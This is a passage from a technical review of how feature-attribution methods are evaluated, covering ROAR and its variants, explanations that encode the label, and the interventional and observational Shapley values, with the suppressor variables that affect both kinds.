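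*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) gives a short proof that RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR) can rank a method that ignores the model above one that correctly names the feature the model relies on. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be fair coins and let $Y = X_1$. Suppose that half of all models rely on $X_1$ and half on $X_2$, which is useless for predicting $Y$. When a model relies on $X_2$, the correct method names $X_2$, and a model retrained without that feature still predicts $Y$ perfectly from $X_1$. A method that names $X_1$ for every model removes the only useful feature, so the retrained model can only guess. ROAR gives a method a higher score when accuracy falls further after retraining, so it ranks the method that ignores the model higher.

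Song and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real image classifiers by blurring attribution maps before the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, across three data sets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing a solid patch destroys more than removing scattered pixels. Song and colleagues also removed pixels from bird photographs without using the model to choose them. Retrained accuracy was 71 per cent when they removed half the pixels at random, but 28 per cent when they removed a random rectangle of the same area. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two methods that did best in their tests seemed to remove whole objects, so those methods may have succeeded at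 least partly because of the shape of the regions they select.

### Moving the test back towards the model

Cai and colleagues agree that ROAR tests whether an explanation has found everything relevant to the task, some of which the model may not have learned. They add that ROAR's results are also distorted because it removes features from the most positive score down, leaving those with large negative scores. Those features count against the predicted class in the original model, often because they are stronger evidence for another class, but they can still carry plenty of information about the right class, which a retrained model learns to use.

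Removing features by the absolute value of their scores deals with this problem but not with redundant features. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest. One version of their test, KEAR, then retrains the whole model. They favour another, KAFT-C, which takes less computation because it freezes the hidden layers and retrains only the final layer. On the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR10 and STL10, all the methods they tested did worse than random under ROAR with 90 per cent of the pixels removed. Integrated Gradients consistently came first under the tests that keep the top features.

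Keeping features is not enough to make this a test of the model. In the example with two coins, the dishonest method that always names $X_1$ would get a perfect result from KEAR. Freezing the hidden layers helps more, since a model that never learned to use $X_1$ may have discarded it before the final layer. The evidence for the new tests is also partly circular. Cai and colleagues expect Integrated Gradients to win because of its theory, and then count its win as evidence for the tests.

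Integrated Gradients does not always perform best. An ImageNet test compared accuracy after keeping the top-ranked pixels with accuracy after removing them. The gap for Integrated Gradients was 21.5 on a convolutional network but only 3.3 on a Swin transformer, nearly indistinguishable from random. One proposed explanation is that contributions cancel along the straight path, as in $(x_1 - x_2)^2$. Adding noise to the points on the path raised the transformer's gap to 30.

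### Selections that give the label away

Another common test scores an explanation by how well the features it selects predict the label. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes how an explanation can score well on this test by selecting irrelevant features. Suppose an explanation for a diagnosis of pneumonia selects the patient's height whenever pneumonia is likely and hair colour whenever it is not. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but anyone who sees that the explanation selected height can infer the diagnosis without knowing how tall the patient is. Puli and colleagues call this encoding.

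They show a subtler form with a numerical example. It has three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$. An explanation selects $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, and never mentions $c$.

- Someone who sees the selected coin and knows *which* coin it is can predict the label with 90 per cent accuracy, because the choice of coin reveals $c$.
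- Someone who knows only that $a = 1$, without knowing why the explanation picked $a$, gives the label 1 a probability of $\tfrac12 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 0.7$.

The difference between 0.9 and 0.7 is due to information from $c$ that the explanation conveys without selecting $c$. Formally, let $E_v$ be 1 when the explanation selects the set of features $v$, and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur, $Y$ still depends on $E_v$ given the values of the features in $v$. If the explanation had selected $c$ along with the relevant coin, knowing which features it selected would have added no information about $Y$ beyond their values.

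ROAR gives this explanation a perfect score. Once the relevant coin is removed, the other two carry no information about the label, so the score doesn't reflect that $c$ was missing from the selection. EVAL-X, which *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced, predicts the label from the selected values alone, using one model trained on inputs with random features hidden, and scores the average log-probability of the true label. The explanation gets $0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 = -0.44$. Adding $c$ to the selection would raise the score to $-0.33$. But if only one feature can be selected, EVAL-X still scores the encoding explanation higher than one that always selects $c$, which gets $-0.69$.

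Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding. The penalty is the mutual information between $E_v$ and the label given the selected values, multiplied by a large constant. In the example, the mutual information is 0.10, and with their constant of 20 the score falls to about $-2.5$. They prove that, with a large enough constant, every encoding explanation scores lower than every non-encoding one. In practice, the analyst has to estimate these probabilities, and errors in the estimates can still make the ranking wrong.

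Encoding also happens unintentionally. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge film reviews and select all the words it had relied on. Each review described the day with one adjective and the film with another, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. In more than 70 per cent of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

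In images, the shape of the removed region can also leak the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that, when the replacement is a fixed colour, the outline alone contains almost as much information about the class as the whole altered image. A retrained model can use the outline, which raises its accuracy and makes the explanation look worse under ROAR. The paper's alternative, ROAD, uses replacements that are harder to detect, and its standard form tests the original model without retraining it. ROAD still favours solid patches, however. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a Gaussian blur improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

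### Explaining one class or the whole prediction

Many attribution methods explain one class at a time, so they give features different scores for "will be readmitted" and "won't be readmitted". Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call these methods class-dependent and show that they can exaggerate the probability of the chosen class. In their example, a patient has a 55 per cent chance of returning to hospital given the full discharge note, which includes the words "denies chest pain". If the explanation drops "denies" because the word counts against readmission, the chance appears to be 80 per cent.

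If the analyst asks for an explanation of the *true* class, the selected features can predict the label better than the full set does, because the explanation method used the label to select them. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage. Explaining the model's predicted class instead removes the leakage on average, but can still make that class look too certain in individual cases.

Distribution-aware methods instead look for features that preserve the whole predicted distribution. SHAP-KL is a Shapley method in which the value of a set of features $S$ is

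$$v_x(S) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(Y \mid x)\,\|\,p(Y \mid x_S)\bigr).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the prediction from the features in $S$ matches the prediction from all the features, and it grows as the two predictions diverge. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 80 per cent given one finding alone, 20 per cent given another alone, and 50 per cent given both or neither. Ordinary Shapley values for the disease are $+0.3$ and $-0.3$, so a reader who sees only the top feature will think the risk is 80 per cent. SHAP-KL gives both findings a score of zero, so a zero score does not mean that a finding is irrelevant.

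Jethani and colleagues compared seven class-dependent methods with three distribution-aware ones on three clinical tasks: detecting a heart conduction fault from electrocardiograms, grading diabetic eye disease from retinal images, and predicting readmission within 30 days from discharge notes. They left Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, and REAL-X out of the test on notes. For each method, they kept the top-ranked 1 per cent of the input, then 2 per cent and so on, and a single surrogate model, trained with random parts of the input hidden, predicted the label from what remained. The score is the average log-likelihood of the true label across these sizes, so values closer to zero are better.

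When the class-dependent methods explained the true class, many of them beat the surrogate's performance on the full input, on all three tasks. SHAP-KL and its faster version, FastSHAP-KL, generally did not, which suggests that leakage caused most of the excess. When the methods explained the predicted class instead, the contest was close:

| Data | Best distribution-aware method | Best class-dependent method |
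|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | REAL-X, −0.068 | Grad-CAM, −0.069 |
| Retinal images | FastSHAP-KL, −1.400 | Integrated Gradients, −1.443 |
| Discharge notes | SHAP-KL, −0.618 | LIME and SHAP-S, −0.614 |

The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap on every dataset except the retinal images. REAL-X ranked first on electrocardiograms but second to last on retinal images. The results are stronger evidence against explaining the true class than for choosing distribution-aware methods in general. Jethani and colleagues still consider class-dependent methods useful when the class is the same for every case, such as when identifying which parts of molecules make them likely to stop bacteria from growing.

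### Real labels or the model's own predictions

The surrogate in the clinical comparison learned from real diagnoses and readmissions, so its scores show how well the selected features predict the target. Puli and colleagues point out that the same machinery can be aimed at a model by replacing the real labels with labels drawn from the model's predictions. This small change in the training data separates several of the tests:

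| Test | What makes the prediction after alteration | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion test, ROAD, direct queries | The original model | The model's output depends on these features |
| ROAR, KEAR | A new model trained on real labels | These features predict the target |
| KAFT-C | The original hidden layers with a new final layer | These features predict the target through what the model learned |
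| EVAL-X, STRIPE-X, with real labels | A surrogate trained on real labels | These features predict the target |
| EVAL-X, STRIPE-X, with the model's predictions | A surrogate trained to imitate the model | These features predict the model's output |

The last row still differs from the first. In the opening example, the model's output is exactly $X_1$, and the model does not use $X_2$. But $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $X_1$, so it predicts 91 per cent of the variance in the output, and an explanation that selects $X_2$ would score well under a surrogate trained to imitate the model.

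## Correlated features and the two kinds of Shapley value

A Shapley value can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use, as can a surrogate trained to imitate the model. When features are correlated, whether this happens depends on how the calculation fills in the values of missing features.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Let $x$ be the case to explain, $S$ the set of features treated as known, and $\bar S$ the missing ones. Interventional Shapley values keep the known features and draw the missing ones from the whole population:

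$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Observational Shapley values draw the missing features only from cases that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

If a patient is 195 cm tall and their weight is missing, the interventional method fills in weights from everybody, including people who are 150 cm tall, while the observational method uses only the weights of people who are 195 cm tall. Some papers call the resulting values off-manifold and on-manifold, respectively, where the manifold is the region of feature combinations that occur in reality.

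Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second feature. Let both features be standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and let the case to explain be $(1, 1)$. Among cases with $X_2 = 1$, the mean of $X_1$ is 0.8, which gives these values:

| Known features | $v_{\text{int}}$ | $v_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

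In the interventional column, $X_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and $X_2$ never adds anything. The scores are therefore 1 and 0. In the observational column, $X_1$ adds 1 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes after $X_2$, and $X_2$ adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 + 0.2) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8 + 0) = 0.4.$$

The same calculation works for any linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ with two standard normal features and correlation $\rho$. The observational score of $X_1$ is

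$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2).$$

The term $\beta_1 x_1$ is the interventional score. The rest is credit transferred between the two features because they are correlated, and $X_2$ gains whatever $X_1$ loses. This transfer is zero when $\rho = 0$.

The two kinds of value also coincide for nonlinear models when all the features are independent. The known features then carry no information about the missing ones, so the population and the matching cases give the same stand-ins for every set $S$. Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of correlation with the linear model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point $(1, 1, 1)$. With independent features, both kinds of value are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, the observational values become 1, 2.4 and 2.6, while the interventional values stay the same.

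### Why an unused feature should get zero

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with the observational formula. That formula is hard to compute, so they assumed the features were independent and approximated it with the interventional formula. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that this was a mistake, because SHAP should have been defined with the interventional formula.

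Their argument separates a person's real features from the numbers that go into the algorithm. The two normally match, but an analyst can type in a different number. Typing in a new height doesn't alter the weight entry, even though tall people tend to be heavier. To measure the effect of setting some inputs, the analyst should therefore leave the others with their usual distribution. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where $do$ means setting a value rather than observing it,

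$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

This formula is called interventional because it is based on intervening on the model's inputs, which cause its output. The intervention takes place inside the computer, so the argument doesn't depend on what causes what in the world.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) states the requirement as an axiom called Dummy. If changing feature $i$ never changes $f$, whatever values the other features have, then $\phi_i$ must be zero. Shapley's own axioms guarantee zero only for a player that adds nothing to the value function $v$ in any coalition, and a feature can change $v$ without affecting $f$. In the table above, adding $X_2$ to the empty coalition raises $v_{\text{obs}}$ from 0 to 0.8, although $f$ does not depend on $X_2$. Observational values satisfy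 Shapley's axioms for $v_{\text{obs}}$ but violate the Dummy axiom for $f$.

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that this could mislead a fairness review. Even if a model does not use a forbidden feature, observational values could give that feature a large score, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the model was sensitive to it. They found the same effect in data from 442 diabetes patients. A lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, used three of the ten features to predict how the disease would progress. The observational method also gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

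They also show that the observational formula can fail badly if an analyst estimates it directly from the training data, by averaging the model's output over the patients who match on the known features. If the measurements are continuous, a patient may share no exact value with any other patient. The average then equals $f(x)$ as soon as one feature is known, so the first feature in the order gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to produce this result. Counting near matches as matches avoids it, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be. The problem comes from this way of estimating the values, not from their definition.

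Janzing and colleagues back their argument about inputs with experiments on linear models, using simulated normal variables in one and smartphone motion measurements in another. They take the correct score to be the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, and find that interventional values come closer to it than observational ones. But that formula is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments could hardly have come out differently and add little support to the argument.

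### Why a model should not face impossible inputs

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that treating dependent features as independent may give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They take the observational values as the true ones and measure accuracy by closeness to them. This standard assumes its conclusion, just as Janzing and colleagues' does. The stronger objection to interventional values concerns the inputs they require.

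*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old whose loan application was rejected. The data include both age and a "life stage" that depends only on age. Kernel SHAP, a widely used implementation of interventional values, ranks life stage as the top feature, with a score of 0.23. To compute this score, it ran the model on combinations such as an age of 35 with the life stage "older", taken from a 63-year-old applicant. No real applicant can have that combination, so the model was never trained on one.

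Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much this can distort explanations. They generated data sets of 10,000 cases with 20 features, where each feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden 0 or 1. In 1 per cent of the cases, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made those cases outliers. An isolation forest, an outlier detector built from random trees, found all of them. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the first five features the five highest scores. Interventional values failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Observational values failed far less often.

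The cause was that combining some features of a "0" case with others of a "1" case creates an outlier that wasn't in the data, which the forest detects. However, Frye and colleagues based the correct answer on how they generated the data, not on the forest's splits, so the test favours scores that follow the data.

They also argue that interventional values can hide a bias. Suppose $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$. The models $f(x) = x_1$ and $g(x) = x_2$ then make the same prediction for every real person. At $(1, 1)$, the interventional scores for the two features are 1 and 0 under $f$ but 0 and 1 under $g$, while the observational scores are one half for each feature under both models. If $X_1$ is a person's sex and $X_2$ is something that reveals it, a developer can reduce the interventional score for sex to zero by replacing $f$ with $g$, without changing any decision about a real person.

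Frye and colleagues did almost exactly this with census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex entry. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5 per cent of the data. Its interventional score for sex was zero, but the two networks had similar observational scores for sex.

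This case is nearly the same as the fairness review that worried Sundararajan and Najmi, but the verdict is the opposite. In both, the model ignores the sensitive feature and its output is still correlated with it. A zero attribution is right for a reviewer who wants to know whether the model uses the feature, but wrong for one who wants to know whether its decisions are correlated with people's sex. Each side's objection is therefore valid for only one of these reviewers.

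A worse problem is that interventional values can also fail the first reviewer. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that rely only on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, for every realistic input. Their designers made the interventional scores for that feature vanish by changing how the models behave on unrealistic inputs. The Dummy axiom allows this because it guarantees that unused features score zero but doesn't prevent used features from scoring zero too.

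Several researchers have sought a compromise between the two kinds of Shapley value. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* keeps the stand-ins within an estimate of the region where real data lie. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) lists axioms for scores that depend on both the model and the density of the data. One axiom requires a score of zero only if neither the model's output nor the density changes with the feature. Lee and colleagues exclude combinations of values that break the rules of the source database, such as the rule that age determines life stage. In the loan example, this lowers the score of life stage to zero and puts age first. The score is zero because age already determines life stage, so it does not show that the model ignores life stage.

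### Doubts about Shapley importance as a whole

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, conclude that Shapley values are generally unsuitable for measuring importance and advise against them except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. They argue on mathematical grounds that treating a model as a game gives the scores properties that people may not expect of an explanation. They also compare the scores with established accounts of what people want from explanations, and find that the game-based approach does not suit the purposes people use it for.

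*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be non-zero for features that are irrelevant to a prediction, and zero for relevant ones. To see how an irrelevant feature can get a non-zero value, suppose two independent sensors are each on half the time, and an alarm sounds if at least one is on. Only the first is on now, which guarantees the alarm, so the second seems irrelevant to this prediction. But the chance of an alarm is 0.75 when we know neither sensor's state and 0.5 when we know only that the second is off. The second sensor's Shapley value is $\tfrac12(0.5 - 0.75) = -0.125$, and the first's is 0.375.

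Because the sensors are independent, both kinds of Shapley value give the second sensor a score of $-0.125$. That score is wrong as an answer to "What was enough to set off the alarm?" but reasonable as a report that the second sensor's state made an alarm less likely. The example supports Kumar and colleagues' advice to begin with what the user wants to know, but it does not show that the scores have no legitimate use.

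### Three experiments on choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's inventors, describe interventional values as true to the model and observational values as true to the data. They argue that the choice between them should depend on the application, and they support this with three experiments, all on linear models.

For a linear model with normally distributed features, they worked out a shortcut for computing the observational values. The slow part of the calculation depends only on the correlations, so an analyst can do it once and then explain any number of cases quickly. The time for that part still grows exponentially with the number of features, although sampling some of the feature orders gives an approximation. In simulations, they needed more samples to get stable scores when the correlations were stronger.

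In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues used American health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years. They trained the model on age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index (BMI). The model assigned a higher risk to a person who died than to one who survived about 77 per cent of the time. BMI's interventional score was zero for everybody because the model did not use it. When they scored BMI alongside the other features, its observational scores were not zero, and the other features' scores shrank.

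So an observational score depends on which features the analyst lists, including features that were never inputs to the model. Chen and colleagues see a use for this when a company removes a sensitive feature from its model, because observational values can show that the output still varies with that feature through the ones that remain. They concede that simpler tools, such as checking the correlations, can also find features that stand in for the removed one.

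In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which applicants would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. Some of the features near the top of the observational ranking were correlated with important ones but had little or no effect on the output themselves.

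This result was close to inevitable, because in a logistic regression, moving a feature to its mean changes the log odds by the coefficient times the deviation, which is the feature's interventional Shapley value. The experiment shows what an applicant would lose by following the observational ranking, but not that the changes would make anyone more likely to repay. Some of the changes are also impossible, such as moving an applicant's age to the average. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing the applicant with a reference person who shares all the features that cannot change. Those features then get zero attribution, and all the credit goes to features the applicant could change.

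The third experiment tested how well each kind of Shapley value identifies the genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso and ranked all 1,000 genes by the average size of their Shapley values. At every cutoff in the list, the observational ranking included more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, which was still better than chance.

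The gap arises because the lasso tends to keep one gene from a strongly correlated group and drop the rest, and it can keep the wrong one. Suppose it keeps a gene with no role in the response and drops a true gene that has a correlation of 0.8 with it. This matches the worked example from the start of this section, with the true gene as $X_2$, so the true gene gets an interventional score of 0 and an observational score of 0.4. If the lasso keeps the true gene instead, the gene with no role gets an observational score of 0.4. Observational values are therefore good for shortlisting genes to test in the laboratory, but they can't identify which gene in a correlated group is responsible.

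Chen and colleagues then tried changing the model instead of the scores. An elastic net adds a second penalty to the lasso's that tends to spread weight across correlated features. Interventional values for the elastic net found more of the true genes than interventional values for the lasso, and did about as well as observational values for the lasso. The observational calculation took six hours on a laptop, whereas tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. For a linear model, a scientist can therefore get most of the benefit of observational values by choosing a learner that doesn't discard correlated features. Chen and colleagues left open whether this works for more complex models.

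### Observational values still explain the model

"True to the data" is a slightly misleading name for observational values. The formula $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ contains the model and the distribution of the features, but not the target $Y$. The values reflect the correlations among the features, and they describe how those features relate to the target only to the extent that $f$ is close to the best possible predictor.

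In the worked example, suppose the target is $X_1$ but the model has learned the relationship backwards, so that $f(x) = -x_1$. The observational scores at $(1, 1)$ are then $-0.6$ and $-0.4$. Both features appear to lower the outcome, although both are positively correlated with it. If a model always gives the same prediction, every feature scores zero, however well it predicts the target.

The mortality experiment has the same limit. BMI's observational score comes from the model's four coefficients and BMI's correlations with the four features. The score would be the same even if BMI predicted death in a way those features do not capture. It measures what can be inferred from BMI about the model's prediction, and a researcher who read it as BMI's importance for survival would be relying on a model fitted without BMI.

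### Estimating observational values

An analyst who wants observational values has to estimate them, because the true distribution of the missing features given the known ones is rarely available. Lee and colleagues point out that errors in this estimate carry over directly into the scores. One approach is to model that distribution and sample values for the missing features from it. The other is to use regression. The average output given the known features is also the best prediction of the output from those features under squared error, so any regression that predicts $f(x)$ from $x_S$ gives an estimate of $v_{\text{obs}}(S)$.

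The most accurate version of the regression approach has generally used a separate model for every set of features. With eight features, that means 254 regressions, which has ruled out models that are slow to train, such as large neural networks. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids the repeated training by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a new data set as part of its input and makes predictions without further training, so the analyst can use the same network for all 254 regressions.

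Olsen and Christensen tested TabPFN on simulated data with eight normally distributed features, where they could calculate the true observational values. The model to be explained had curved effects and interactions, and the correlation between neighbouring features ranged from 0 to 0.9. Methods that assume normal data were the most accurate, but their assumption was correct here. On data that were not normal, those methods became notably worse. At correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, TabPFN beat the methods that learn the distribution without assuming its shape.

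Across Olsen and Christensen's simulations and five real data sets, TabPFN gave the best results in most cases. Tree-based regressions were slightly better when the model being explained was not smooth, but they took much longer. The number of feature sets still doubles with each added feature, so Olsen and Christensen used data sets with few features. With 1,000 genes, researchers would have to sample the sets or group the genes.

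However accurate they are, these estimates still describe the model's output, because that is what the regressions learn to predict.

### Genes, disease stage and the order of features

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, combine groups of features with information about what comes before what. Their data cover 845 patients with colorectal cancer, of whom 253 had a relapse or other event that ended progression-free survival. The features are gene activity, the stage of the tumour, the patient's age and sex, and the side of the bowel the tumour was on.

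In studies like this, genes can affect the outcome by affecting the stage of the disease. A model that already has the stage and other clinical variables therefore has much of the information the genes provide, and adding the genes often improves its predictions very little. This usual test measures only the genes' unique importance, so researchers may wrongly conclude from it that the genes hardly matter.

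*Asymmetric Shapley values*, a method introduced in a 2019 paper of that name, deals with this by leaving out some orders of arrival. If genes influence disease stage, the method counts only the orders in which the genes come before stage. With genes, stage and one other feature, that leaves three of the six orders. Van de Wiel and colleagues treat all the genes as a single feature, which also makes the calculation feasible.

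In the worked example, let $X_1$ be the disease stage and $X_2$ the genes, and let the model again use only $X_1$. If only the order with the genes first counts, the genes get 0.8 and the stage gets 0.2, compared with 0.4 and 0.6 when both orders count. Van de Wiel and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulation with four features, where the genes had half the importance of the disease stage under ordinary observational values and twice its importance under asymmetric ones.

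Interventional values would defeat the purpose here because the model in the worked example never uses the genes, so their interventional score is 0 in any order. van de Wiel and colleagues therefore use observational values, arguing that anyone who accounts for the direction of an effect should also account for the correlation it produces. They add that prediction models for genes are often sparse, and that the two kinds of value differ most in sparse models.

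Their scores still depend on the fitted model. Each patient's scores divide up the model's prediction for that patient. The scores for the whole data set divide up a measure of the model's accuracy, such as the share of variance explained. These scores therefore use the real outcomes, but only to judge that one model.

The scores also depend on the assumed causal direction, which the correlations cannot confirm. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows this for linear models with two correlated features by comparing three explanations of the correlation: one feature affects the other, each affects the other, or a third factor affects both. Ordinary observational values are the same in all three situations. Causal Shapley values differ because they fill in missing features according to what would happen if somebody changed the known ones in the real world. In the worked example, the genes get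 a causal score of 0.4 if changing them would change the disease stage, but 0 if a third factor produces the whole correlation.

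## Features that help a model but are unrelated to the target on their own

The sparse models above ignored features that predict the target. A model can also depend heavily on a feature that is unrelated to the target on its own, even if the model is perfect. Such a feature, called a suppressor, helps by removing noise from another feature. In Janssen and colleagues' simulation, $x_2$ is a suppressor.

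### A perfect model that needs an unrelated feature

Suppose a sensor on the scalp picks up a brain signal $Y$ mixed with electrical interference $D$, and a second sensor picks up only the interference. Let $Y$ and $D$ be independent standard normal variables, so that the two features are

$$X_1 = Y + D, \qquad X_2 = D.$$

The model $f(X) = X_1 - X_2$ recovers $Y$ exactly. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1/2$, which explains half of the variance of $Y$. The best prediction from $X_2$ alone is the mean of $Y$, because $X_2$ is independent of $Y$. The suppressor $X_2$ therefore has a stand-alone importance of 0 but a unique importance of ½.

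When $Y = 1$ and $D = -1$, the sensors read 0 and −1, and the model's output is $0 - (-1) = 1$. The interventional Shapley values (weight times deviation from the mean) are $1 \times 0 = 0$ for $X_1$ and $-1 \times -1 = 1$ for $X_2$. $X_2$ therefore gets all the credit for detecting the brain signal, even though it never records that signal. The calculation is correct, because the first sensor's reading is exactly average and only the second sensor's low reading indicates that the signal was strong.

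Observational values split the credit equally between the two sensors. If only $X_1 = 0$ is known, the expected output is $X_1/2 = 0$. If only $X_2 = -1$ is known, the expected output is also 0, because the output equals $Y$ and the interference carries no information about $Y$. The expected output is 1 only when both are known, so whichever sensor is added second gets all the credit, and each sensor's average over the two orders is ½.

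Over the whole population, the average size of the interventional scores is 1.13 for $X_1$ and 0.80 for $X_2$, so the suppressor would look prominent on a SHAP summary plot. The observational averages are 0.63 for $X_1$ and 0.28 for $X_2$.

Permutation importance also gives the suppressor a positive score. Shuffling $X_2$ makes the model subtract interference recorded at a different moment, which raises the expected squared error from 0 to 2. Shuffling $X_1$ raises it to 4. The two sensors look equally important if judged by the model's weights, which are 1 and −1. If the second sensor recorded $D/10$ instead of $D$, its weight would have to be −10 to give the same predictions.

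### The statistical association property

Concern about suppressors in attribution goes back to brain imaging, where Stefan Haufe and colleagues used small examples in 2014 to show that a linear model can give large weights to measurements that have no statistical relation to what it predicts. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a noise probe in an unaffected region to remove noise from the signal. An attribution method may highlight both regions, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the disease involves the unaffected one.

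Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, a paper that first appeared in 2021, turned this warning into a requirement. They argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this the statistical association property. A method that gives feature $j$ a score $e_j$ has the property if

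$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \text{ is not independent of } Y.$$

The property requires only that any feature given a nonzero attribution be associated with the target. A method can still give zero to an associated feature, since the model may not use it. A method that gave every feature zero would also have the property, so the property is at most a minimum requirement.

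Haufe and colleagues argue that most uses of attributions depend on high-scoring features being related to the target. They list checking a model and its data for faults, discovering new scientific associations, and finding possible interventions, such as changing a patient's medication. A suppressor with a high score could mislead someone in each case. In the sensor example, changing the interference would not affect the brain signal.

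### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the scores that common methods give in a problem much like the sensor example. The target is a class, −1 or 1. Both features contain normally distributed noise with correlation $c$, but only the first also contains the class. Whenever $c$ is not zero, the best classifier gives weight to the second feature, and most of the methods give that feature a nonzero score.

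Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and both kinds of SHAP assign importance to the suppressor. Partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output as one feature varies and the others keep their usual distribution, also show an effect of the suppressor. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest input change that would alter the decision, also change it. In the sensor example, the nearest input to $(0, -1)$ with an output of 0 is $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, so both readings change by the same amount.

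Two methods, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) and the activation pattern, account for the correlation between the features and assign the suppressor an importance of zero. FIRM calculates the model's average output for each value of a feature and takes the standard deviation of those averages. The activation pattern is the covariance between a feature and the model's output. The table shows the results of several methods on the sensor example.

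| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ (the suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Model weight, or gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Interventional Shapley value at $(0, -1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Observational Shapley value at $(0, -1)$ | ½ | ½ |
| Rise in squared error when the mean replaces the feature | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| FIRM | 0.71 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

The benchmark paper tested the same question on images of 8 by 8 pixels. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Each image was the sum of three parts:

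- a class signal, in one patch at the upper left and another at the lower left;
- a distractor unrelated to the class, in the same upper-left patch and another at the upper right;
- correlated noise over the whole image.

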